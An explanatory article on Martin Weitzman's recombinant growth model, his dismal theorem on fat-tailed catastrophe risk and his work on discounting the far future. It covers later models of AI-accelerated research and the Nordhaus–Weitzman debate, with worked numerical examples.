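# Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem and recombinant growth model in the economics of AI risk

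## Weitzman's career and how to model growth from combined ideas

Martin Weitzman (1942–2019) was an American economist who worked mainly on the environment and climate change. He took his doctorate at MIT in 1967 under Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, then taught at Yale, at MIT and, from 1989 until his death, at Harvard. In 1998 he published a model of recombinant growth, which describes what limits economic growth when new ideas come from combining old ones. He also studied how to act under deep uncertainty, when a society cannot learn the probability of a catastrophe from experience, and his best-known result on that subject is the dismal theorem of 2009. He wrote almost nothing about AI, but economists who do write about it use his models, or closely related ones, to study how much AI could speed up growth and how much to spend on avoiding an AI disaster.

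### Utility, risk aversion and discounting

Economists usually rank risky choices by expected utility. They score each possible outcome by how good it would be, multiply each score by the outcome's probability, and add up the results.

The harm from a risk then depends on relative risk aversion, written η, which measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises. In the usual formula, that value is proportional to 1/c^η, where c is consumption. Halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them at η = 2 and eight times as much at η = 3. A person with η = 2 would prefer a certain 81 to an even chance of 50 or 200, although the gamble averages 125.

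The discount rate is the yearly rate at which people mark down future benefits relative to present ones. At 5 percent a year, a benefit of 100 that arrives in fifty years counts for about 9 today. At 1 percent, it counts for about 61. A rule that Frank Ramsey published in 1928 sets the discount rate equal to pure impatience (ρ) plus η times the growth rate of consumption. Growth matters because richer descendants gain less from an extra unit of consumption, and η measures how quickly that gain shrinks as consumption rises. With ρ at 1 percent, η at 2 and growth at 2 percent, the discount rate is 5 percent.

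### The 1998 model, step by step

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to an agricultural station that breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties. The model starts from a stock of A useful ideas. Each idea can pair with every other, which gives A(A − 1)/2 pairs. A stock of 100 ideas has 4,950 pairs, and a stock of 200 has 19,900, about four times as many. Researchers have already tried the older pairs, so the number of untried pairs in any period, which Weitzman wrote as H, is the current count minus the previous one. Some fraction π of these untried pairs turns out to be useful. The successes join the stock, and in the next period they can pair with everything in it.

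If π never changed, growth would eventually accelerate without end. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay from the newsletter New Things Under the Sun, gives an example with 100 starting ideas and a 1 percent success rate. The first round yields 49 new ideas, and the second yields about 60 from 6,076 untried pairs. For a while this looks like ordinary exponential growth, but then the number of untried pairs jumps from 1.6 million in period 5 to 153 million in period 6.

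Someone still has to test the pairs, however, and the essay puts the cost at $1 million each. The American economy, at its 2020 size of $21 trillion, could test 21 million pairs a year by spending all of its output. Testing the pairs in period 5 would take less than a tenth of that output, but testing those in period 6 would take seven times as much as the whole economy produces.

Weitzman built this constraint in by letting the success rate depend on how much money each pair gets. If J is total research spending, the number of new ideas is

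ΔA = H · π(J/H)

Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, requires π to be zero at zero spending, to rise ever more slowly as spending per pair increases, and to have a finite slope at zero, π′(0).

An invented example shows the effect of that shape. Suppose the success rate is x/(x + 10), where x is spending per pair in millions of dollars, and the annual research budget is $1 billion. With 100 untried pairs, each gets $10 million and half succeed, which yields 50 new ideas that year. With 1,000 pairs the yield is 91, with 10,000 it is 99, and with a million it is still just under 100. The ceiling is π′(0) times the budget, so adding pairs can't raise it, but doubling the budget raises it to 200. This ceiling is the processing limit. In Weitzman's words, growth is ultimately constrained by "our ability to process an abundance of potentially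 new ideas into usable form".

Weitzman's long-run growth rate (equation 38 in the 1998 paper) comes straight out of this. In the notation of Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, it is

g = F(s_K, s · L · π′(0))

where F is the economy's production function, s_K the share of output that people save as capital, s the share they spend on research, and L the labour force. The number of pairs does not appear. Growth is constant, and it depends on how much a society saves, how much it puts into research, and how many useful ideas a dollar of research buys once untried pairs are plentiful.

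The result holds only if the two shares stay fixed, the labour force does not grow, and output has constant returns to capital and knowledge-augmented labour taken together, so that doubling both doubles output. It also requires π′(0) to stay constant as knowledge accumulates, which is the condition that matters most for AI. Growth can halt if ideas become steadily harder to combine, or rise towards infinity if they become steadily easier. Weitzman explored both cases, and as the essay points out, he could say which conditions lead to which outcome but not which conditions the world satisfies.

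Suppose an economy grows at 2 percent a year and, as is commonly assumed, capital has an exponent of one third in production and knowledge-augmented labour two thirds. Under the formula, if AI multiplies the supply of candidate ideas by a thousand and does nothing else, long-run growth stays at 2 percent. If AI instead halves the cost of turning candidates into working ideas, growth rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), to about 3.2 percent, and stays there. A tenfold fall in cost raises growth to 9.3 percent, which would be extraordinary but still constant.

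Tsur and Zemel dropped the fixed shares and let a planner choose them. Weitzman's constant research share is the best policy in the long run, but an economy may first do no research at all or put all its income into it. Long-run growth becomes (r − ρ)/η, where r is the long-run return on capital. This is Ramsey's rule solved for growth. An economy grows forever only if r exceeds ρ and it starts with enough capital for its stock of knowledge. Otherwise it stagnates, no matter how many combinations remain untried. With ρ at 1 percent and η at 2, halving the cost of processing in this model raises growth from 2 percent to about 3.5 percent.

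### Combinations inside the standard growth model

Weitzman's model stayed at the edge of growth theory for two decades. The usual equation for new ideas came from Paul Romer and Charles Jones, and in it the output of ideas depends on the number of researchers and the existing stock, each raised to some power, with no combinations in sight. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, put combinations underneath that equation in order to ask what AI would change. Their version is

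dA/dt = β · R^δ · [(2^(A^φ))^θ − 1] / θ

R is the number of researchers, and the exponent δ (λ in the original) is below one if they duplicate each other's work. Each researcher can reach only A^φ of the A existing ideas, with φ between zero and one, so the share of knowledge a researcher can reach shrinks as A grows. Counting combinations of every size, A^φ ideas can form 2^(A^φ) combinations, a number that grows far faster than the number of pairs in Weitzman's model. The parameter θ governs how well researchers turn a larger space of combinations into discoveries, and β scales the whole expression.

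As θ goes to zero, the bracketed term divided by θ becomes the logarithm of the number of combinations. The logarithm undoes the exponential, leaving β · ln 2 · R^δ · A^φ, which is the Romer–Jones equation. The standard model is therefore the special case in which researchers gain almost nothing from the combinatorial explosion.

A small θ makes a large difference, but not at first. The table takes a single researcher, β = 1 and φ = 0.5.

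| Stock of ideas | Ideas within reach | New ideas, θ = 0 | Growth of stock | New ideas, θ = 0.1 | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.9 | 6.9% | 10 | 10% |
| 400 | 20 | 13.9 | 3.5% | 30 | 7.5% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 34.7 | 1.4% | 310 | 12.4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 69.3 | 0.7% | 10,230 | 102% |

With θ at 0.1, growth slows at first, much as it does with θ at zero, and accelerates only later. Anyone who fitted this model to the early rows would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

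AI can enter the model through three parameters, φ, β and θ. Search tools that help people find relevant existing work raise φ. Of the three, only φ has a permanent effect on the growth rate. Long-run growth equals δ times population growth divided by (1 − φ), so if δ is 1 and population grows at 1 percent, moving φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises growth from 2 to 2.5 percent. A higher β or θ raises growth only temporarily. Agrawal and colleagues treat a higher θ as the effect of tools such as deep-learning systems that predict which molecules are worth investigating.

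The θ result deserves some suspicion. It is temporary because the model assumes that θ falls back to zero as knowledge grows, on the ground that complexity eventually overwhelms any search technology. If θ settled at any positive value instead, growth would eventually rise without bound. Agrawal and colleagues say they prefer their assumption because unbounded growth rates would break any reasonable growth model. That is a good reason for a modeller, but it isn't evidence about search. The essay comes closer to an argument by pointing out that 266 ideas already allow about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, and that the American patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 subclasses. These numbers rule out trying every combination, but they are much weaker evidence about the limits of guided search, which θ describes and which tries only some combinations.

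### When combinatorial search gives only steady growth

In the models described so far, an idea either works or doesn't. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) instead treated each combination as a recipe whose productivity is a random draw from a probability distribution. Progress means finding a recipe more productive than any found before, so only the highest draw matters.

How fast the maximum rises depends on the tail of the distribution. If the tail is thin, so that extreme outcomes become rarer at least exponentially fast, each improvement is far harder to find than the last. With a normal distribution centred on zero, a researcher at productivity 0 needs two draws on average to find something better. At 1 they need about six, and at 5 more than three million. But the number of recipes also grows exponentially, since N ingredients give 2^N recipes. For an exponential distribution,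 the best of n draws is roughly ln n, so the best recipe is roughly 0.69 × N, or about 7 for ten ingredients, 14 for twenty and 28 for forty. The logarithm cancels the exponential, as it did when θ went to zero. If N grows at a steady percentage rate, so does productivity.

The result depends on the shape chosen for the tail and how fast the number of tested recipes is assumed to grow. The Pareto distribution is the standard example of a fat-tailed distribution, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially.

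| | Thin (exponential) tail | Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| Tested recipes grow exponentially | Productivity rises by equal steps; its growth rate fades towards zero | Steady exponential growth |
| Tested recipes grow combinatorially | Steady exponential growth | Growth explodes |

The upper right cell is a 1997 model by the economist Samuel Kortum, and the lower left is Jones's model. Researchers could in principle use data to tell the two apart, since a constant flow of record-breaking ideas fits Kortum's model and a rising flow fits Jones's.

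In the lower row, tested recipes can grow combinatorially only if sorting through them costs almost nothing. Research budgets grow exponentially at best, so if every recipe needed a paid test, the upper row would apply and, with a thin tail, growth would slow. Jones wrote that our ability to process combinations limits us, which is almost exactly Weitzman's phrase, but the limits differ. In Weitzman's model people pay for every test, whereas in Jones's they sort the possibilities for free and pay to develop the promising ones. The essay supports Jones's assumption by citing the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who described how sterile combinations never even came to mind, but then expresses doubt that human minds can keep sorting this way forever.

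### AI, competition and the distance between ideas

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models which combinations of ideas firms attempt, rather than how many are possible. Each research firm chooses how far apart the ideas it combines should be. More distant combinations succeed less often but are worth more when they do. AI performs some share of research tasks and makes success more likely at every distance, with a proportionally larger increase for more distant combinations. A successful firm holds a monopoly until a rival displaces it. A more distant success also opens more follow-up research to everyone, including rivals. Firms enter freely as long as research is profitable.

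Automation therefore makes bold projects easier but shortens the time a firm has to profit from them. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a monopoly with a 5 percent yearly chance of displacement is worth ten years' profit; at a 15 percent chance, it is worth five. In the baseline simulation, firms try more distant combinations as automation rises until AI does about 80 percent of research tasks. After that they choose closer ones, while knowledge growth keeps rising. In a variant where distant successes create more follow-up opportunities for rivals and crowding matters less, this reversal comes at about 25 percent, and growth peaks near 70 percent. If follow-up opportunities did not depend on distance, there would be no reversal. Bazzichi and colleagues also find that, with automation and the number of research firms held fixed, firms choose combinations that are too close together for society's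 good, as long as a single discovery does not raise the stock of knowledge by more than about 172 percent.

They chose these parameter values for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so the 80 percent figure is not a forecast. The paper's first version, from March 2026, reported that under full automation the distance would collapse to zero and AI would undermine the knowledge creation it was meant to speed up. But that version measured AI's power in research with a formula that multiplied by the human share of tasks, so full automation made that power zero by construction. A later revision drops the formula and no longer predicts the collapse.

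### What a user of these models has to decide

Anyone who applies these models to AI has to say whether AI helps find promising combinations, test them, or both. A laboratory that can test 1,000 candidates a year, of which 1 percent work, makes ten discoveries. If AI only proposes ten times as many candidates, the laboratory still makes ten. If AI picks better candidates, so that 5 percent work, it makes 50, and perfect selection would raise that to the maximum of 1,000. If AI instead makes tests ten times cheaper, the laboratory makes 100 discoveries on the same budget, and there is no arithmetic limit to the gains from cheaper tests. Combining the 5 percent success rate with the cheaper tests gives 500.

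In Weitzman's terms, selection and cheap testing both raise π′(0), while extra candidates only raise H. Some evidence suggests that selection alone is not enough. Bazzichi and colleagues cite two studies of pharmaceutical research in which AI helped most where firms had enough expertise in the field to filter out false positives.

A wrong choice usually shows in the results. If growth explodes, the first thing to check is whether the model treats testing as free. This can be done by multiplying the number of combinations people examine in the model by any plausible cost per test and comparing the total with output. The essay's period 6 fails this check because testing would cost $153 trillion in an economy of $21 trillion. The opposite mistake, letting AI add candidates but never affect the cost of testing, is harder to notice. The model will then show no effect of AI on long-run growth,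 but only because the user assumed it.

The harder decision is whether to assume that the cost of testing keeps falling as knowledge grows. A one-time fall raises the growth rate but leaves it steady. If each new idea makes the next one cheaper to process, for instance when AI research improves the AI that does the testing, then π′(0) rises with the stock of ideas and Weitzman's limit no longer keeps the growth rate constant. Bazzichi and colleagues keep growth steady by having the price of AI rise in proportion to knowledge, which they too present as an assumption.

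The historical record points away from an explosion in growth. Agrawal and colleagues cite the economist Robert Gordon's figures for growth in American total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital cannot explain. It fell from 1.89 percent a year between 1920 and 1970 to 0.40 percent between 2004 and 2014, even as the number of researchers rose exponentially. So ideas seem to have become more expensive to process for most of a century. However, the data stop in 2014, and human researchers did nearly all the processing during that period.

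## How to value a catastrophe whose probability cannot be learned

In Weitzman's dismal theorem, a fat tail of bad outcomes makes the value of protection explode, much as a fat tail of good outcomes makes growth explode in Jones's recipe model. Weitzman (2009) had global warming in mind when he presented the theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, but the mathematics is not specific to the climate.

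### The theorem in steps

Weitzman measured how much uncertainty about the future matters by the value today of one extra unit of consumption that is certain to arrive later. If today's consumption is 1 and future consumption is C, this value is the average of 1/C^η over all possible futures, multiplied by a constant factor for impatience, so poorer futures count for more.

The logarithm of consumption is easier to work with, since 1/C^η equals e^(−η ln C). If ln C follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a known spread (standard deviation) s, the average of 1/C^η is e^(η²s²/2). At η = 2, this average is 1.6 for a spread of 0.5, 7.4 for a spread of 1, about 3,000 for a spread of 2 and 66 million for a spread of 3. It rises very fast but is finite for every spread.

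Now suppose people don't know s and have to estimate it from n observations, which Weitzman loosely compared to the findings of n scientific studies. They start with a prior belief that gives each spread a weight proportional to 1/s^k. After they update by Bayes' rule, the probability of a very large spread falls only as 1/s^(n + k). The sum n + k is the knowledge index, and a lower sum means a fatter tail.

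Averaging the normal distributions over all the possible spreads gives a Student-t distribution. It resembles a normal distribution near its centre, but far from the centre its density falls only as a power of the distance. The table compares the two for 10 observations, k = 1, an estimated spread of 1 and η = 2. The last two columns show each outcome's contribution to the average, which is the value of an extra unit multiplied by the outcome's probability density.

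| Fall in ln C | Consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Contribution, normal | Contribution, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 55 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 22,000 | 0.03 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 490 million | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 350 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 120 million |

The worst outcomes are so rare under the normal distribution that they add almost nothing to the average. Under the Student-t, outcomes beyond some point add more the worse they get, so the average has no finite value. More data makes that point more extreme but doesn't remove it. With 100 observations, the contributions of very bad outcomes shrink until consumption is down to about a billionth of a trillionth of today's level, then grow without limit.

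The economist John Geweke published the normal-to-Student-t example in 2001. Weitzman extended it to almost any starting distribution with an unknown scale, and to any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number.

### Why the answer depends on λ

Nobody can live on a billionth of a trillionth of today's consumption. Weitzman therefore put a floor, D, under consumption, at which the society dies, and he tied it to the value of a statistical life. Economists infer that value from what people pay to avoid small risks. Someone who would give up $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death values a statistical life at $10 million. The parameter λ is the same rate of exchange for a whole society, in multiples of one period's consumption, and it fixes the floor:

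D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1))

At η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. Weitzman took the value of an individual life to be roughly 100 times yearly consumption. He thought the figure for civilisation, or for life on Earth, was presumably much higher, and tried 1,000 as an example. The floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption when λ is 100 and about 0.1 percent when λ is 1,000.

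With a floor, the value of a sure future unit is always finite, but by the theorem it grows without bound as λ rises, for any n and k. Adding a floor to the example above shows how much this matters.

| λ (rounded) | Floor on consumption | Value, spread known | Value, 10 observations | Value, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 7.4 | 22 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 7.4 | 70 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 7.4 | 380 | 8 |

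If people know the spread or have plenty of data, the floor makes almost no difference. But if the spread is unknown and they have only 10 observations, lowering the floor from 1 percent to 0.01 percent multiplies the answer by 17. Enough data would make the effect of any given floor negligible, but however much data there is, a low enough floor would still change the answer substantially. A society can't collect many observations of its own destruction, and there is no market price for civilisation from which to infer λ.

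### The 83 percent example

To show that this could matter in practice, Weitzman calculated what a society would pay to remove a small chance of ruin. At η = 2, utility above the floor is 1/D − 1/C, which equals λ at today's consumption and zero at the floor. A probability q of ruin lowers expected utility to (1 − q)λ. If the society instead pays a share w of its consumption to remove the risk, its utility is λ + 1 − 1/(1 − w). Setting the two equal gives

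w = λq/(1 + λq)

If q is 0.5 percent, the society would give up 33 percent of its consumption when λ is 100, 83 percent when λ is 1,000, and 98 percent when λ is 10,000.

This argument differs from the dismal theorem, although Weitzman used it to illustrate the theorem's relevance. The calculation assumes a known 0.5 percent probability of a single disaster of fixed size, so it needs no fat tail. It gives a large number because λ is large. A reader can accept the 83 percent while rejecting the theorem, and the theorem provides no particular reason to accept a λ of 1,000.

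The length of the period also matters, since λ counts periods of consumption. If the model uses ten-year periods instead of one-year periods, a λ of 1,000 becomes 100, and the 83 percent of one year's consumption becomes 33 percent of ten years' consumption. Percentages quoted from this formula should therefore include the length of the period.

### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's replies

The main critic of the theorem was William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built DICE, the oldest and best-known model combining the climate and the economy. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he granted that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distributions, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Weitzman replied within months in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and both men returned to the subject over the next two years.

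Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, identified two conditions for the dismal theorem to hold. Utility must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the tail must be fat enough that the harm from worse outcomes grows faster than their probability falls. To see how fat real tails are, he collected ten-year falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The chance of a fall shrank roughly as a power of the consumption left, with an exponent of about 4.2 for all the disasters in his sample. Even with a lower exponent of 3, each further halving of consumption is eight times rarer but, with relative risk aversion of η = 2, makes an extra unit of consumption only four times as valuable, so the expected value of that unit stays finite.

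Nordhaus calculated that with an exponent of 3, the dismal theorem would apply only if η were at least 4. Since his exponents describe cumulative probabilities, the threshold for η should be 3, which is still above the usual value of 2. The margin is smaller for falls of more than 70 percent, where he estimated an exponent of only 2.4. That tail would be fat enough for the theorem to apply at η = 3, though the estimate has a wide error range and relies heavily on Liberia's civil war.

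Much of the disagreement is about which quantity has the fat tail. Nordhaus fitted a power law to consumption, whereas Weitzman derived one for the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme losses far more likely. In the Student-t example, a disaster that halves consumption twenty times is about 1,000 times rarer than one that halves it ten times, but it makes an extra unit of consumption a million times more valuable. National collapses can't show which tail is right for the whole world, because a ruined country can still get trade and aid from its neighbours.

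Weitzman called the point about conditions "essentially correct" but disputed who carried the burden of proof. He argued that Nordhaus could defend a gradual climate policy only by assuming that the tail was thin even after allowing for every doubt about the model and its parameters, which nobody could claim to know. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) added that a policymaker who gives each view a 50 percent chance should lean towards the fat tail, much as a homeowner with conflicting advice should lean towards buying fire insurance. He is right about which way to lean, since a mixture of a fat and a thin tail is itself fat, but the argument doesn't determine how much insurance to buy.

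Nordhaus also objected to what the usual utility function implies near zero consumption. Suppose an asteroid might destroy the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay even when the probability is 10⁻²⁰. Weitzman replied that Nordhaus used the same function in his own models, so the objection only showed that those results also depended on an uncertain choice of function. In his 2011 article he called infinity "a side show" and said the real issue was that the answers are not robust. The floor does avoid the extreme payment in the asteroid example, but only by making every answer depend on λ. With λ at 1,000 and a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the formula gives a payment of 10⁻¹⁷ of consumption, less than a cent for the whole world.

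A narrower dispute concerned the evidence on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman took from each of 22 published studies the temperature that warming had a 5 percent chance of exceeding, and averaged these to get 7°C. Nordhaus pointed out that averaging is wrong if the studies are even partly independent. In his example, one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000. Averaging their error margins gives 0.36, while pooling the data gives 0.02. Weitzman answered that most climate scientists regard the studies as different models, not as repeated samples from one model. He added that he would still find the numbers disturbing if the correction cut the chance of exceeding 7°C from 5 percent to 2 percent.

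Nordhaus's statistical point is sound, but it mostly affects how likely high temperatures are, and the theorem depends on the shape of the tail. Weitzman's 2011 article shows how weakly data constrain that shape. He fitted a fat-tailed Pareto distribution and a thin-tailed normal distribution to the same two figures, a median of 3°C and a 15 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The Pareto gives a 1.4 percent chance of exceeding 10°C, and the normal gives less than one in a million. Nordhaus used ice-core records to derive an upper limit of about 12°C per doubling of CO2, which would remove the fat tail in temperature. Weitzman considered this insufficient because nobody knows how much damage even 10°C would do.

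*The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) found no universal rule for when cost–benefit analysis applies. Nordhaus expected people to learn about the climate in time to change policy and avoid the worst, according to Chicago Policy Review's summary of the article, *Once In A Centillion Years*. Weitzman was less hopeful. He agreed that waiting would make sense if the damage were quickly reversible. But if carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be at about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialisation. Weitzman had the better evidence on this point, at least without a technology that removes carbon dioxide quickly.

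Nordhaus also objected in his 2010 paper that the theorem does not include policy. If nobody can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they add to the expected loss but have no bearing on how much to spend. Weitzman had already accepted this in his original paper, where he wrote that the key questions are how much it costs to thin the tail and how much thinner that spending makes it.

### Later tests

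Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, looked for the fat tail in estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne. They ran three climate–economy models 100,000 times each with randomly drawn parameters, and measured the tail's thickness with a tail index. An index below 1 means the average doesn't exist, as the theorem predicts, and an index above 2 means both the average and the variance do.

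Two of the models, DICE and PAGE, did not support the theorem. DICE's index ranged from 6.6 to 18.6 with the standard estimator. The third model, FUND, supported the theorem at low discount rates. With η at 1, FUND's index was 0.54 when pure impatience was 0.1 percent a year and 3.5 when it was 3 percent. Anthoff and Tol also examined 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers, which the journal version, *Testing the dismal theorem* (2022), says offer "qualified support".

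The thin tails are weaker evidence than they look, because modellers choose the input distributions. PAGE, for instance, draws its parameters from triangular distributions, which have a highest and a lowest possible value. The FUND result also qualifies Weitzman's suggestion that the debate over discounting may matter less than the debate over catastrophe. So does *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011), which found that in a model with fat-tailed inputs, welfare depended strongly on the tail, but time preference still mattered under some plausible assumptions.

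Other work changes the utility function or the economy around it. In *Weitzman meets Nordhaus* (2011), Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues state which utility functions avoid the problem in a climate–economy model with catastrophic risk. A simple option is a function, such as exponential utility, that gives an extra unit of consumption a finite value even at zero consumption. But exponential utility has an odd implication for poverty. If it matches η = 2 at today's average consumption, an extra unit is worth only 7.4 times as much to someone with nothing as to an average person today. Anthoff and Tol also cite Millner, who found that the theorem fails once the model lets people cut emissions, and Horowitz and Lange, who found that it fails once people can adjust their saving and investment.

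New evidence can fatten the tail as well as thin it. In the example with 10 observations, an eleventh exactly at the mean makes an outcome ten spreads below the mean about a third as likely as before. An eleventh observation three spreads from the mean makes the same outcome almost seven times as likely, because it raises the estimated spread. In 2026 Freeman, Groom, Nesje and Wagner studied how new climate evidence changes the tail.

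### Checks before using the theorem

The first step in applying the theorem to a new risk is to estimate how large the loss could be. If the risk can destroy only one industry or region, the loss is limited and ordinary cost–benefit analysis is enough. The theorem matters only for risks that could destroy nearly everything, and only if some available policy would make the worst outcomes less likely.

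The spread must also be unknown. Astronomers know many asteroid orbits and roughly how often large asteroids have hit the Earth, so n + k is high and the tail is fairly thin. A process with no precedent has a low n, so the user has to defend the prior belief that takes the place of data.

The utility function is also a modeling choice. The usual function with η above 1 falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and this alone can produce the result. Running the same model with a utility function that has a lower bound will show how much of the result depends on that assumption.

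The last step is to vary the floor and check whether the answer changes. Trying λ at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 is enough. For a one-in-a-million chance of ruin, the formula gives payments of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent of consumption, so the answer is only as reliable as the guess about λ. In a simulation, this check can be falsely reassuring, because 100,000 runs will usually include no one-in-a-million event. The floor will then seem not to matter because no run came near it.

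## How to discount the far future, insure against the worst and restrain lone actors

Societies pay for most protection now and benefit from it decades or centuries later, so its value depends on the discount rate as well as on λ.

### Averaging discount factors instead of rates

Ordinary discounting at 4 percent a year makes a disaster four centuries away count for less than a fiftieth as much as the same disaster three centuries away, though few people would care much about the difference. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, started from the fact that nobody knows the right rate for the distant future. That rate depends on how productive capital will be by then, which in turn depends on technology, the environment and much else that people today cannot predict.

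Weitzman's solution was to work out what a future benefit is worth today under each possible discount rate, then average those values. Suppose the rate will be either 1 percent or 7 percent forever, with equal probability. The last column gives the single rate that would produce the same average.

| Years until $1,000 arrives | Worth today at 1% | Worth today at 7% | Average | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
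| 10 | $905 | $497 | $701 | 3.6% |
| 50 | $607 | $30 | $318 | 2.3% |
| 100 | $368 | $0.91 | $184 | 1.7% |
| 200 | $135 | less than $0.01 | $68 | 1.35% |

Averaging the rates instead would give a rate of 4 percent and value the benefit after a century at $18, a tenth as much. At long horizons the 7 percent scenario contributes almost nothing to the average present value, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible rate. The rates in the table are averages over the whole period, but the rate for the hundredth year alone is already about 1 percent.

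The uncertainty has to be about something lasting. If the rate instead jumped randomly between 1 and 7 percent each year, high and low years would offset each other. The effective rate would stay just below 4 percent forever, and the $1,000 due in a century would be worth $19 today.

To put numbers on the uncertainty, Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, surveyed 2,160 economists. Their recommended rates had a mean (μ) of 3.96 percent and a standard deviation (σ) of 2.94 percent. The replies roughly followed a gamma distribution, which gave the method its name. For that distribution the effective rate in year t is

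R(t) = μ / (1 + tσ²/μ)

This comes to 1.9 percent in year 50, 1.2 percent in year 100 and 0.5 percent in year 300. Weitzman recommended a rounded schedule of 4 percent for the first five years, 3 percent up to year 25, 2 percent up to year 75, 1 percent up to year 300, and zero after that.

The schedule depends on what the replies measure. If they express different values, averaging discount factors gives the most patient people nearly all the weight in the long run, because the others place almost no value on the distant future. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) calls this a "dictatorship of the patient". But if each reply is an independent estimate of one true rate, 2,160 replies are enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.06 percentage points, and the effective rate hardly falls. Nordhaus made a similar point about pooling studies of climate sensitivity.

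Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed more than 200 experts and found less disagreement about the rate for risk-free projects. More than three-quarters would accept 2 percent. At a constant 2 percent, $1,000 a century from now is worth $135 today, close to the $122 that the formula gives for the 2001 survey. For $1,000 three centuries from now, the values are $2.50 and $26, so the choice between the constant rate and the formula matters mostly beyond the first century.

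### Why averaging future values seems to give the opposite answer

The French economist Christian Gollier reversed the argument by averaging future values instead of present values. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.72 at 1 percent and to $1,097 at 7 percent, which averages $550. By that standard, a project that costs a dollar today is worth doing only if it returns at least $550 in a century. If people average present values, $5.42 is enough. Gollier's effective rate is 6.3 percent over a century, and it rises towards the highest possible rate as the horizon lengthens.

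Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). They showed that both methods had ignored how much an extra dollar is worth in each possible future. If the rate is 7 percent, people a century from now will be far richer, so the $1,097 should count for much less.

When η = 1, people consume the same amount today whichever rate turns out to be true, so averaging present values with equal weights is already right. In a century, however, an extra dollar will be worth about 400 times as much in the 1 percent world as in the 7 percent world. Weighting Gollier's two future values to correct for this lowers their average from $550 to $5.42, the same answer as before. At other values of η, the weights on today's values change too, but the two methods still agree, and the effective rate still falls towards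 the lowest rate.

The proof assumes that people save optimally and that the rate, once known, is permanent, and it does not justify the simple formula in general. Gollier (2014), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, argued that no standard social preference generally supports that formula, although Britain, France and Norway use it for long-term policy. The case for a falling rate is therefore good where uncertainty is lasting, but the case for any exact schedule is much weaker.

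### A lower rate for projects that still pay in a disaster

A project's discount rate should also reflect the economic conditions in which the project pays off. Investors demand a higher return from assets that do well only when the economy does. American shares have returned about 7 percent a year after inflation, and short-term government debt about 1 percent. A payoff 150 years away is worth 8,000 times as much today when discounted at 1 percent as at 7 percent.

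Weitzman (2013), in *Tail-Hedge Discounting and the Social Cost of Carbon*, proposed splitting a project's expected benefits into a share that rises and falls with the economy and a share that is independent of it. He discounted the first share at 7 percent and the second at 1 percent, then added the results. If the shares are equal, the arithmetic is the same as in the table above, so the rate starts at 4 percent and averages 1.7 percent over a century. But here the rate falls toward 1 percent for a different reason, which is that part of the project still yields benefits when the economy has collapsed.

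The discount rate has a large effect on the social cost of carbon. An American government group had used three climate–economy models and a constant rate of 3 percent to estimate it at $21 per ton of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had the figure recalculated with a rate that starts at 3 percent and then declines, which corresponds to one-third of the benefits moving with the economy, and it rose to $183. The figure was $140 with half the benefits moving with the economy and $45 with five-sixths.

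Nobody knows the right share for climate policy. Most models make damage proportional to output, so a richer world loses more and cutting emissions is most valuable in good times, which implies a high share. Someone who worries mainly about warming severe enough to wreck the economy would choose a low one. Weitzman suggested one-half as a starting point for discussion. His formula may also set too high a rate for true insurance. Its lowest rate is 1 percent, for benefits unrelated to the economy, but a project that is more valuable in a collapse should have a lower rate.

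### Emission targets as insurance

*GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (Weitzman 2012) combines discounting with fat tails. It calculates how much of its consumption a society would give up permanently, starting now, to avoid the warming from a given concentration of greenhouse gases. In the model, the damage arrives all at once after 150 years. With η at 3, growth at 2 percent and no pure impatience, the discount rate is 6 percent, so a dollar then is worth about a hundredth of a cent today.

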